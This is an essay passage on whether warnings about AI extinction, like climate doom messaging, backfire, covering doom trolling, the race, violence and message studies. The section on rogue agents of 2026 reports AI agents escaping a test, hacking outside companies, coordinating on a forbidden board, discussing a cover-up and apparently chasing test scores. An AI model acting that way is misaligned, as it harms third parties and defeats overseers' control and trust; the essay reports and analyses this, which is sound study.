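Landau-Taylor's view is close to this one. He thinks that people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't arrived after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted the argument for it. Because he also thinks there is a large audience for stories of doom, he advises readers to demand a complete argument before believing one, and to judge each prediction on its technical merits. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* similarly recommends that people use the history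 of end-times movements to notice their own biases, including tendencies to underestimate catastrophes as well as overestimate them. In *The Prophet and the Algorithm*, Minakov observes that climate scientists speak of last chances and points of no return much as preachers do. This resemblance may explain why some listeners distrust them, but it isn't evidence about the climate.

Critics of climate and AI warnings, often the same people, argue that past predictions of catastrophe failed, so new ones should be doubted. This argument is weaker against climate science, because failed predictions can't outweigh direct measurements of warming. There is less direct evidence about AI, so the record of failed predictions deserves more weight there. That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts the year the world will end.

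### What the rogue agents of 2026 changed

By the autumn of 2026, the direct evidence had grown. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its agents had hacked other companies, and Meta disclosed one. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also got into RubyGems, a library of code that programmers share. The researchers who discovered this said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials.

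METR, which tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had no permission to use. About 700 of them joined the attack. The Nation adds that they discussed how to cover it up. OpenAI's report indicates that it took the company until a week after the attack ended, four days after Hugging Face had made it public, to work out that its agents were probably responsible.

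These incidents show that AI systems can escape control outside fiction, so part of the argument about losing control of AI is no longer speculative. Agents pursued a goal by means nobody had authorised, coordinated with one another, and harmed organisations outside the test. Outsiders could study the agents' messages, much as the reviewers of Wallace-Wells's article could check his claims against published data.

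The argument about extinction is still hypothetical. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, wrote that the attack felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but this was an intuition, since nobody can measure that distance. *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (Worrall, 2026), published on the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That, replied that hacking a weak computer system does not equal global doomsday. Worrall is right, because to cause extinction, agents would also have to keep running after people tried to stop them, gain enough power outside computers to kill everyone, and pursue some aim that led them to do it. METR thought the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

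How much the attack should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on what they believed before. Suppose such an attack is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% should raise it to about 9.5%, while someone who put it at 0.01% should raise it to about 0.02%. Both should be more worried, but they would still disagree about as much as before. It would be a mistake for a sceptic to ignore the attack or for a campaigner to treat it as proof.

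### "Doom trolling"

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, introduced the term "doom trolling" in a New York Times essay in June 2026. Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’ and why are AI leaders leaning so heavily into* quotes his definition, in which companies "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause" while acting helpless to prevent them. Anthropic had just published a report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compared this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed.

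He argued that if the companies believe their products might lead to widespread harm, perhaps even human extinction, they should stop at once and use all their resources to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he said, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Others had already accused the companies of using such warnings as advertising. In April, The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had described an early model, GPT-2, as too dangerous to release. The company later released it, and no disaster followed. By October, Serazio (2026) had made the same accusation in the business press, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and Stoppel (2026) had made it in German, in *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* ("Why are AI companies, of all people,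 warning of the apocalypse?").

Dario Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a company can believe AI is dangerous and still have a reason to build it. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All, Say People Trying To Sell* (2026) mockingly quotes a passage in which he argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company leaves the field to its rivals, and 15% if it stays and influences them. That company could sincerely warn of a 15% risk and still think that stopping would increase it.

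Newport's comparison with Ford doesn't account for this possibility. If Ford stopped selling dangerous trucks, its customers would be safer whatever other carmakers did, but a superintelligence built by any one company could threaten everyone. Newport told PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that no product safety rule allows a company to cause harm because a foreign competitor might do so too. That principle is a good one for products that mainly endanger their buyers, but what it requires is less clear when a rival's product could kill the same people.

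But Amodei's defence depends on estimates that outsiders can't check, made by a company that earns a lot of money if it continues. If its presence makes its rivals hurry, staying could raise the risk from 20% to 25%. Newport is right to be suspicious of a calculation that justifies what a company already wants to do. He has shown that the companies owe the public a better argument, but not that they must be either reckless or lying.

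Newport also weakened the charge of lying. He suggested to PBS that alarming predictions make a company seem important, attract engineers, and encourage regulations that small competitors can't afford. But he thought the main explanation was that people in Silicon Valley talk this way among themselves. He doubted there was a clever plan, because the warnings had "terrified the whole country". If he is right about the culture, many executives probably mean what they say.

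He did notice that executives, after months of predicting the end of white-collar jobs, softened those predictions around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public. The timing suggests a commercial motive, although Sam Altman explained the change by saying he had been wrong.

The companies' response to the agent incidents is a better test. If danger were simply good advertising, they would have had reason to publicise the attacks. Anthropic and Meta did come forward. But according to The Nation, OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and insisted that their actions at RubyGems were "benign". OpenAI seems more willing to discuss a future danger, which makes its products sound powerful, than damage it might be held responsible for. This supports a milder version of Newport's charge, that commercial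 interests influence which dangers a company talks about, but it doesn't show that the future danger is imaginary.

### How the interest objection changes

Mann's interest objection is almost the reverse of Newport's. Mann says climate doomism helps polluters by discouraging their opponents, whereas Newport says AI doom helps AI companies by impressing recruits and investors. Readers of Newport's blog contrasted AI companies with fossil-fuel companies, which knew their products were harmful and tried to hide it.

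Unlike Mann's charge, Newport's doesn't depend on how doom messages affect the public, because an AI company could attract investors whether people despaired, protested or took no notice. The source of the messages is also easier to show, since the heads of AI companies sign their warnings.

The objection is still a poor guide to whether the warnings are true. It gives people a reason to discount what Altman or Amodei says about the power of their own products, but much less reason to discount Yudkowsky, who wants to close those companies down.

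Other critics say the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Lennard (2026) mentions data centres and weapons in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Bode (2026) thinks, in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, that the press is ignoring a deadlier problem, which is that American regulators no longer function. Bill Gates made a similar complaint about the "doomsday view" of climate change.

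Some evidence counts against the distraction charge, at least for the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. If extinction had been crowding out other worries, it should have ranked higher. But a poll of the general public can't show whether the warnings distract editors or politicians, and this one was taken before the incidents of 2026. Some safety advocates fear the opposite, that a broad campaign about jobs and data centres would lead to laws that don't cover extinction.

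### Paralysis and distress

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the objection closest to Mann's, that talk of existential threats discourages people from dealing with them. Like critics of climate doomism, he treats it as obvious that such talk paralyzes people. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* replies that there seem to be no data to support this, and its author reports that such fears inspired their own research. One person's experience doesn't settle the matter, and only experiments with AI messages could show how the average reader responds.

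Newport raised a different harm when he told PBS that people made miserable by the companies' messages write to him. Distress matters even if it has no effect on what people do. But the climate surveys found that distressed people are often active, so letters like these are poor evidence that anyone has given up. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that his task was less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". In Witte's terms, he thinks his audience already perceives the threat but lacks a sense of efficacy.

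### Do the warnings speed up the race?

In a 2025 essay, Landau-Taylor accuses the campaigners of encouraging the people they wanted to stop. For years they argued that superintelligence was possible, enormously powerful and likely to kill everyone. In his account, entrepreneurs accepted the first two claims and set out to build it.

A good deal of historical evidence supports Landau-Taylor's view that warnings about AI can backfire by drawing people and money into building it. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference about the risks, and months later they were among OpenAI's founders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the safety movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021 Amodei and others left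 OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing safety. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether raising awareness might backfire like this, and both thought it entirely plausible.

Transformer agrees that a famous warning, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. It also quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, as saying that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". It is harder to say how much later today's AI would have arrived without the warnings. Investors had other reasons to be interested in a technology that might do most office work, and someone else might have started similar companies a few years later.

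Landau-Taylor expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did. If campaigners convince Washington that AI is the key to the future, he argues, it will develop AI for the military instead of stopping it. In June 2026, according to PBS, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had warned was too dangerous for general release. The ban was an early sign of how officials might react. It treated AI as something to keep from other countries, which is compatible with Landau-Taylor's prediction, but it still restricted who could use the model.

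He also argues that a delay would not help, because American institutions are getting worse and would handle the technology less well later. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, says that dangerous AI would probably do some damage before it could wipe out humanity, so slowing development would give people more time to respond. The agent attacks of 2026 look like that kind of damage. A delay would also give researchers more time to work on alignment, and their results could accumulate even under a bad government. But Landau-Taylor is right that campaigners should explain what they would do with the extra time.

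This charge has no close parallel in the climate debate. A frightening article about 4°C of warming doesn't make coal more attractive to investors, but investors who read a frightening article about superintelligence also learn how powerful it would be. Landau-Taylor compares the AI campaigners to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to coal plants being built. Those environmentalists made the mistake of blocking a cleaner source of energy, whereas the AI campaigners made the dangerous technology sound worth building. Campaigners can reduce this risk by saying less about what superintelligence could achieve and more about why nobody would control it, and by addressing voters rather than investors.

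### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that his backpack contained a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection with the first man.

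Abrams responded by calling for less apocalyptic language. She reports that the suspect had said on a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end the human race. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and to accept violence as a way to stop it. She argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She wants executives to keep disclosing dangers, but in language based on "facts and not fear".

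Her own figures show that such beliefs seldom lead to violence. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of American adults, about 100 million people, thought they were living in the end times. Almost none of them have attacked anyone. An apocalyptic belief may still contribute when someone is already inclined to violence, but a few cases aren't enough to show how much.

Separating fact from fear is also harder than her advice suggests. If Evan Hubinger thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, he can't say so without being frightening. He can still leave out war metaphors and avoid calling particular people murderers. Campaigners can also refuse to hint at violence. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all forms of intimidation. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips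 circulated of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down.

Transformer uses the climate movement to argue that warnings don't reliably cause violence. Activists have spent decades telling the public that climate change threatens human survival, without a comparable rise in attacks on oil executives. Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. This is plausible, although Buck and her colleagues found that people who expect climate change to make society collapse are more likely to approve of sabotage and threats. AI warnings may be riskier in one respect. They often involve a handful of companies and a deadline a few years away, so a desperate person could more easily imagine that attacking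 one man would save the world.

Killing an AI executive wouldn't stop others from building the technology because, as Yudkowsky points out, other companies would soon overtake any that held back. It would also give governments less reason to listen to anyone who shared the killer's fears.

Softer language about extinction would also have little effect on the people who celebrated the attack. Transformer found that many of them were outside the AI safety movement, making jokes on Reddit and Instagram. It links their reaction to anger at unaccountable billionaires. Some of the jokes resembled those about the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024, a case unrelated to AI.

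The charge that warnings encourage violence is almost the reverse of Mann's objection. Both could be true of different people, but they call for different remedies. Mann wants to tell people that it isn't too late, which would not calm someone who thinks there is just enough time to stop the companies by force. That person needs to hear that violence would fail and there are lawful ways to help.

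## Which climate findings carry over to warnings about AI

Researchers in three recent studies measured what people believed after being warned that AI could end humanity. None of the studies was designed to test Pinker's claim that talk of existential threats paralyses people, but they show which climate findings might also hold for AI.

### How AI warnings change what people think

Critics such as Lennard and Bode say talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi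 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher than the control group's, which could easily be chance. People also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

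These results count against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, points out that they don't settle whether extinction warnings distract editors, funders or regulators.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether it matters if writers say that an AI system "thinks", and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions in a single session, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. One excerpt compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures.

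The 97 people who read this packet and passed a comprehension test had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society afterward. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but the evidence for this was weaker, with the data about 37 times as likely if their confidence had changed. The results were inconclusive on whether they became more afraid of humans losing control of AI.

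The fall in confidence may be a warning sign, because in Witte's model people who lose faith in the remedies tend to avoid the subject. But a person who stops trusting safety tests may support a ban instead. The researchers also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may account for some of the fall. They asked about AI's effect on society in the same words both times.

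In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at Nate Soares's March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match before-and-after answers for 89 of them. Among those 89, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, rose from 50% to 70%.

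The change was smaller than those medians suggest, because people chose from ranges such as 40% to 60% and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer twice. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

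These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers, so the survey is weak evidence of how the general public would react. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their answers measured how dangerous they thought AI would be if nobody intervened. Giving a higher answer to that question isn't a sign of fatalism. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, which would be surprising if the talk had convinced many people that nothing could help.

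All three studies measured beliefs or concern about AI. Hoes and Gilardi also included a petition for responsible AI development as a measure, but the effects they report in the article are on perceptions. None of the researchers measured despair or asked participants whether it was too late to act. The studies therefore show that a warning can make people think AI is more dangerous, but not whether it makes them give up.

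### How many people think AI will destroy humanity

Polls in 2026 come closer to measuring fatalism, though not very close. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September, after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

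The 17% in Politico's poll may include both fatalists and people who think AI will destroy humanity unless someone stops it. Climate polls can be ambiguous in the same way. In YouGov's poll, far more Americans thought extinction likely than said it was too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Politico's pollsters could learn more by counting how many of the 17% favour a pause, since people who think a pause would be useless have little reason to want one.

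Public First asked the same questions in Canada and four European countries. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) ("People want to slow down AI development") reports that an average of 12% across the six countries thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. Ross estimated that a similar share of Canadians are climate doomers, but Ross counted people who believed action no longer mattered, and Public First didn't ask about that.

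Other polls suggest most worried people still want something done. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If both figures cover the same people, at least 59% were concerned and also supported standards, which is about four in five of those concerned. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, but 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

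People seem less sure that anyone will act. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found little confidence in either political party to manage AI. Some people also feel that they have no choice about using it. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, one young man said AI was "forced upon me" because Google adds it to his searches. Another respondent had switched search engines to avoid it. People who can't keep AI out of their search results may doubt that they can influence what AI companies build, though neither respondent was talking about extinction.

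### Avoiding a date of defeat

*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, advises AI campaigners not to organise their warnings around a single threshold. The campaigner suspects that the arrival of AGI is becoming the kind of threshold that 1.5°C of warming was for the climate movement. People who see AGI as the decisive moment may conclude that the fight is over as soon as a company announces it.

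Climate campaigners can promise that action will always make a difference, but AI campaigners can't honestly do the same. Every fraction of a degree matters in the climate campaigners' case, whereas extinction either happens or it doesn't. There may also be a real point of no return with AI. If a company builds a superintelligence that nobody can stop, later protests and laws would achieve nothing.

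Someone warning about AI can still say that every reduction in the risk matters. Cutting the chance of extinction from 20% to 19% saves an average of 80 million lives in a world of eight billion people. Yudkowsky's points for "dignity" rest on the same idea. But while people can measure a tenth of a degree of warming, nobody could observe a one-point fall in the chance of extinction. Campaigners would need visible successes, such as a new law or a company agreeing to outside inspection, and would have to argue that these reduce the risk.

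There are also good reasons not to name a date. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so any date is likely to be wrong. Suppose a group had said in 2025 that the world must act before AI systems could attack a company on their own. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the group's supporters could reasonably have asked whether they had lost. The group would have done better to describe such an attack in advance as a sign that governments should act faster.

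A mistaken belief that it is too late to prevent an AI catastrophe would also be harder to correct than the same belief about climate change. When people misread the IPCC's "final warning", one of its scientists could correct them. Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers published an international report on AI safety in 2025, but experts still disagree enormously about the chance of extinction, and no scientific body can yet speak for them on whether there is time to prevent it.

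The same campaigner regrets that the climate movement long treated adaptation as surrender. Al Gore, the former American vice president, called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992, though he had changed his mind by 2008. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, have urged societies to adapt to advanced AI as well as try to control which systems companies build, because control becomes harder as more companies can build them. This advice is sensible for hacking, fraud and lost jobs. Nobody can adapt to extinction, but some measures that help societies adapt to those problems might also make it less likely. Better-protected computers, for instance, would leave rogue AI agents fewer machines to run on.

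### Something for people to do

The experiments on fear appeals and climate advocacy give some support to pairing a threat with an action, but a suitable action is difficult to find for AI. Someone worried about the climate can insulate her home or eat less meat, which helps slightly even if nobody else does it. If she is worried about AI, she can stop using chatbots, but that has almost no effect on whether a company builds superintelligence. Writing to politicians, voting, protesting or joining a group works only if enough other people do it too and governments respond.

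In another way, AI may be an easier problem than climate change. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while *Notes from the other existential risk* counts only a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two countries that matter, at least for now. If a few governments can regulate those companies, the public doesn't have to change how it lives. Warnings could give this as a reason to think collective action could work. But the companies also promise large benefits, including cures for diseases, which makes restraint harder to argue for than it was with fossil fuels.

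People may also doubt that a pause would help if they expect another country to carry on. In Public First's poll, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States shouldn't fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. *Notes from the other existential risk* answers such doubts by pointing to China's record on climate change. China refused binding targets for years and contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels.

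China's shift on climate shows that a government's position can change within 15 years. But China could make money from solar panels while reducing emissions, whereas it would have to give up possible profits and military advantages to stop building superintelligence. Campaigners would need a different precedent, such as nuclear arms control, to show that a government would accept such losses because its rivals did.

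Public opinion in other countries is more encouraging. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading worldwide") reports that majorities in several of the six countries would accept falling behind in the AI race for a safer approach. Campaigners could tell people this, because those who overestimate how many others want to win the race may think a pause is less achievable than it is.

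### Everyday harms first

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that the danger of extinction is real but argue that campaigners should not lead with it when recruiting the public. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They also point out that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement.

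An October 2025 study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

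*Notes from the other existential risk* gives similar advice. It bases this on the years climate campaigners spent talking about net zero and scientific consensus instead of matters closer to daily life, such as heat that closes schools. It also cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were concerned about job losses and 27% about AI escaping human control, the lowest figure for any concern.

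The message test is weaker evidence than it may appear, because participants only said which messages would move them, and nobody checked whether they signed or wrote anything. A ranking also can't show whether the lowest-ranked message helps, does nothing or puts people off. In focus groups, the same researchers found that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which ranked highest, might therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

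The ranking also fits badly with the claim that people turn away from reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are such reminders, yet they did better than messages about inequality, mental health or extinction. Extinction messages may have done worse because people can't picture how AI would cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological effects they describe apply to AI warnings. They also ran their test before AI agents attacked real companies, so people may now find the danger less abstract.

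Campaigners who think extinction is the main danger can object, with some justification, that leading with jobs misstates it. Wallace-Wells misled readers by what he left out, and a campaigner who expects everyone to die could do the same by talking only about unemployment. She might also lose people's trust when they learned what she really thought. But Trippenbach and colleagues don't ask anyone to deny the risk of extinction. A group can begin with a harm that people recognise and then explain, in the same leaflet, why it expects worse.

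More seriously, everyday and catastrophic harms from AI often have different causes. Heatwaves today and 4°C of warming later both come from greenhouse gases, so cutting emissions helps with both. An age limit on chatbots may protect a lonely teenager, but it does nothing to prevent a company from losing control of a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about such cases will lead to broader rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for harm, but they admit that campaigns could stall at minor measures like parental controls.

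Campaigners can reduce this problem by choosing everyday harms that share a cause with the catastrophe. The agent attacks of 2026 are the best example, because the systems involved had escaped control. Someone whose company lost data in such an attack would understand from experience part of the argument about extinction. Job losses have a weaker connection to extinction, though slowing the development of more capable systems would address both.

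Judging by Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, campaigners can probably warn about both AI catastrophe and job losses without losing the readers who care most about jobs.

Most people have heard about climate change for decades, so another frightening article tells them little that is new. The public knows little about AI risk, and at Harvard, people who knew little about it changed their estimates most. Campaigners may therefore achieve more by first explaining how AI could escape control than by assuming that readers already know. But exaggerations can also persuade newcomers, and a good counterargument might move them back just as easily. Gallup (2026) reports that familiarity with AI has risen in every age group, so there may soon be fewer newcomers to persuade.

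### Building a broad movement

*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against waiting for a disaster to persuade everyone. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 didn't lead to action in proportion to the problem. The essay cites the social philosopher Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system, all at the same time. The climate movement made more progress after it grew beyond scientists to include school strikers, campaigners against fossil fuel investments and a group of elderly Swiss women who went to court. According to the essay, AI safety has a crisis in the Hugging Face attack and plenty of policy proposals, but no comparable movement.

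Polls suggest there are enough people to form one. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump's voters favoured a pause in development and 40% wanted it to continue, while 58% of voters on the left favoured a pause. Agreeing in a poll takes little effort, though, and a photograph with Fortune's report shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

A broad movement would also have trouble agreeing on what to ask for. Climate campaigners disagree about nuclear power and carbon taxes, but most want lower emissions, which scientists can measure. People worried about AI include parents who want safer chatbots, workers who want to keep their jobs and researchers who want to stop superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues identify one promising group they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites". Members of this group protest more than most people and fear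 for their jobs, but they use AI heavily and trust it more than average. They might support stricter rules but oppose a shutdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Compromise is riskier for AI campaigners than for climate campaigners. A climate coalition that wins half the emissions cuts it wanted still prevents some warming, but an AI coalition that wins a slower race only delays extinction if superintelligence still escapes control. That delay would be valuable if researchers or governments used it well, so people who think slowing down is insufficient can join the coalition and say openly that they want more.

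### One warning, rewritten

Suppose a campaign group thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction if companies continue to race towards superintelligence, and a 5% chance if governments enforce a ban. Its current leaflet reads:

> Companies are racing to build superintelligence, and nobody knows how to control it. There is a 20% chance that it will kill every man, woman and child on Earth. The companies will not stop, and time is running out.

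The leaflet gives readers a grave threat and nothing to do about it. Its last sentence also suggests that trying would be pointless. The group could write this instead:

> If companies keep racing to build superintelligence, we think there is a 20% chance that it will kill everyone on Earth. Some experts think the danger is far smaller, and others think it is greater. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on another company that nobody had told them to make. A much more capable system could be much harder to stop. Governments can still prevent companies from building superintelligence, because it would take enormous data centres that inspectors can find. We think an enforced ban would cut the danger to about 5%. Public campaigns helped bring about the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, and about half of Americans already want to pause AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders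 has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. You can use the form below to ask your senators to support it, and come to our meeting on Tuesday to plan what to do next.

The group has kept the 20% figure and the sentence about everyone dying, so it hasn't softened the warning. It now says clearly that the figure assumes the race continues. If the group thought a ban had a 10% chance of happening, its overall estimate would be 18.5%, so it should not present 20% as the chance of extinction regardless of what people do. Where it had predicted that the companies will not stop, it now describes a way to stop them, and it gives no date after which readers should give up.

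The new claims about efficacy must be as accurate as the claims about danger. The leaflet doesn't say that the bill will probably pass, because Trump has rejected the idea of a ban. It also doesn't call nuclear treaties a close precedent, because voters have no comparable memory of superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the people who campaigned for those treaties remembered the Second World War, and that images of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger easy to imagine.

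This kind of rewriting works only for people who think a remedy would help. A much gloomier campaigner could still use the leaflet with her own numbers, but a fatalist could not honestly write it, because she believes no action would work.

Nobody has tested whether the new leaflet would work better than the old one. Admitting that experts disagree might make readers take the threat less seriously, although omitting the disagreement would give them a false picture. The sentence about how many Americans want a pause might not help, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that appeals to consensus did less well than messages about concrete risks. The new leaflet is also about four times as long, and in the 63-country tournament of climate messages, longer exercises seem to have left people less willing to do a tedious task afterwards.

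A proper test would randomly give people the old leaflet, the new one or an unrelated text of similar length, then count the letters they actually sent. If 3% of people wrote to their senators after reading the old leaflet and 4% after reading the new one, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also ask readers whether they think it is too late and whether they feel despair, then ask again some months later. Committed campaigners would need a separate experiment, because a sample of the general public would include too few of them to tell whether the warnings were exhausting them.
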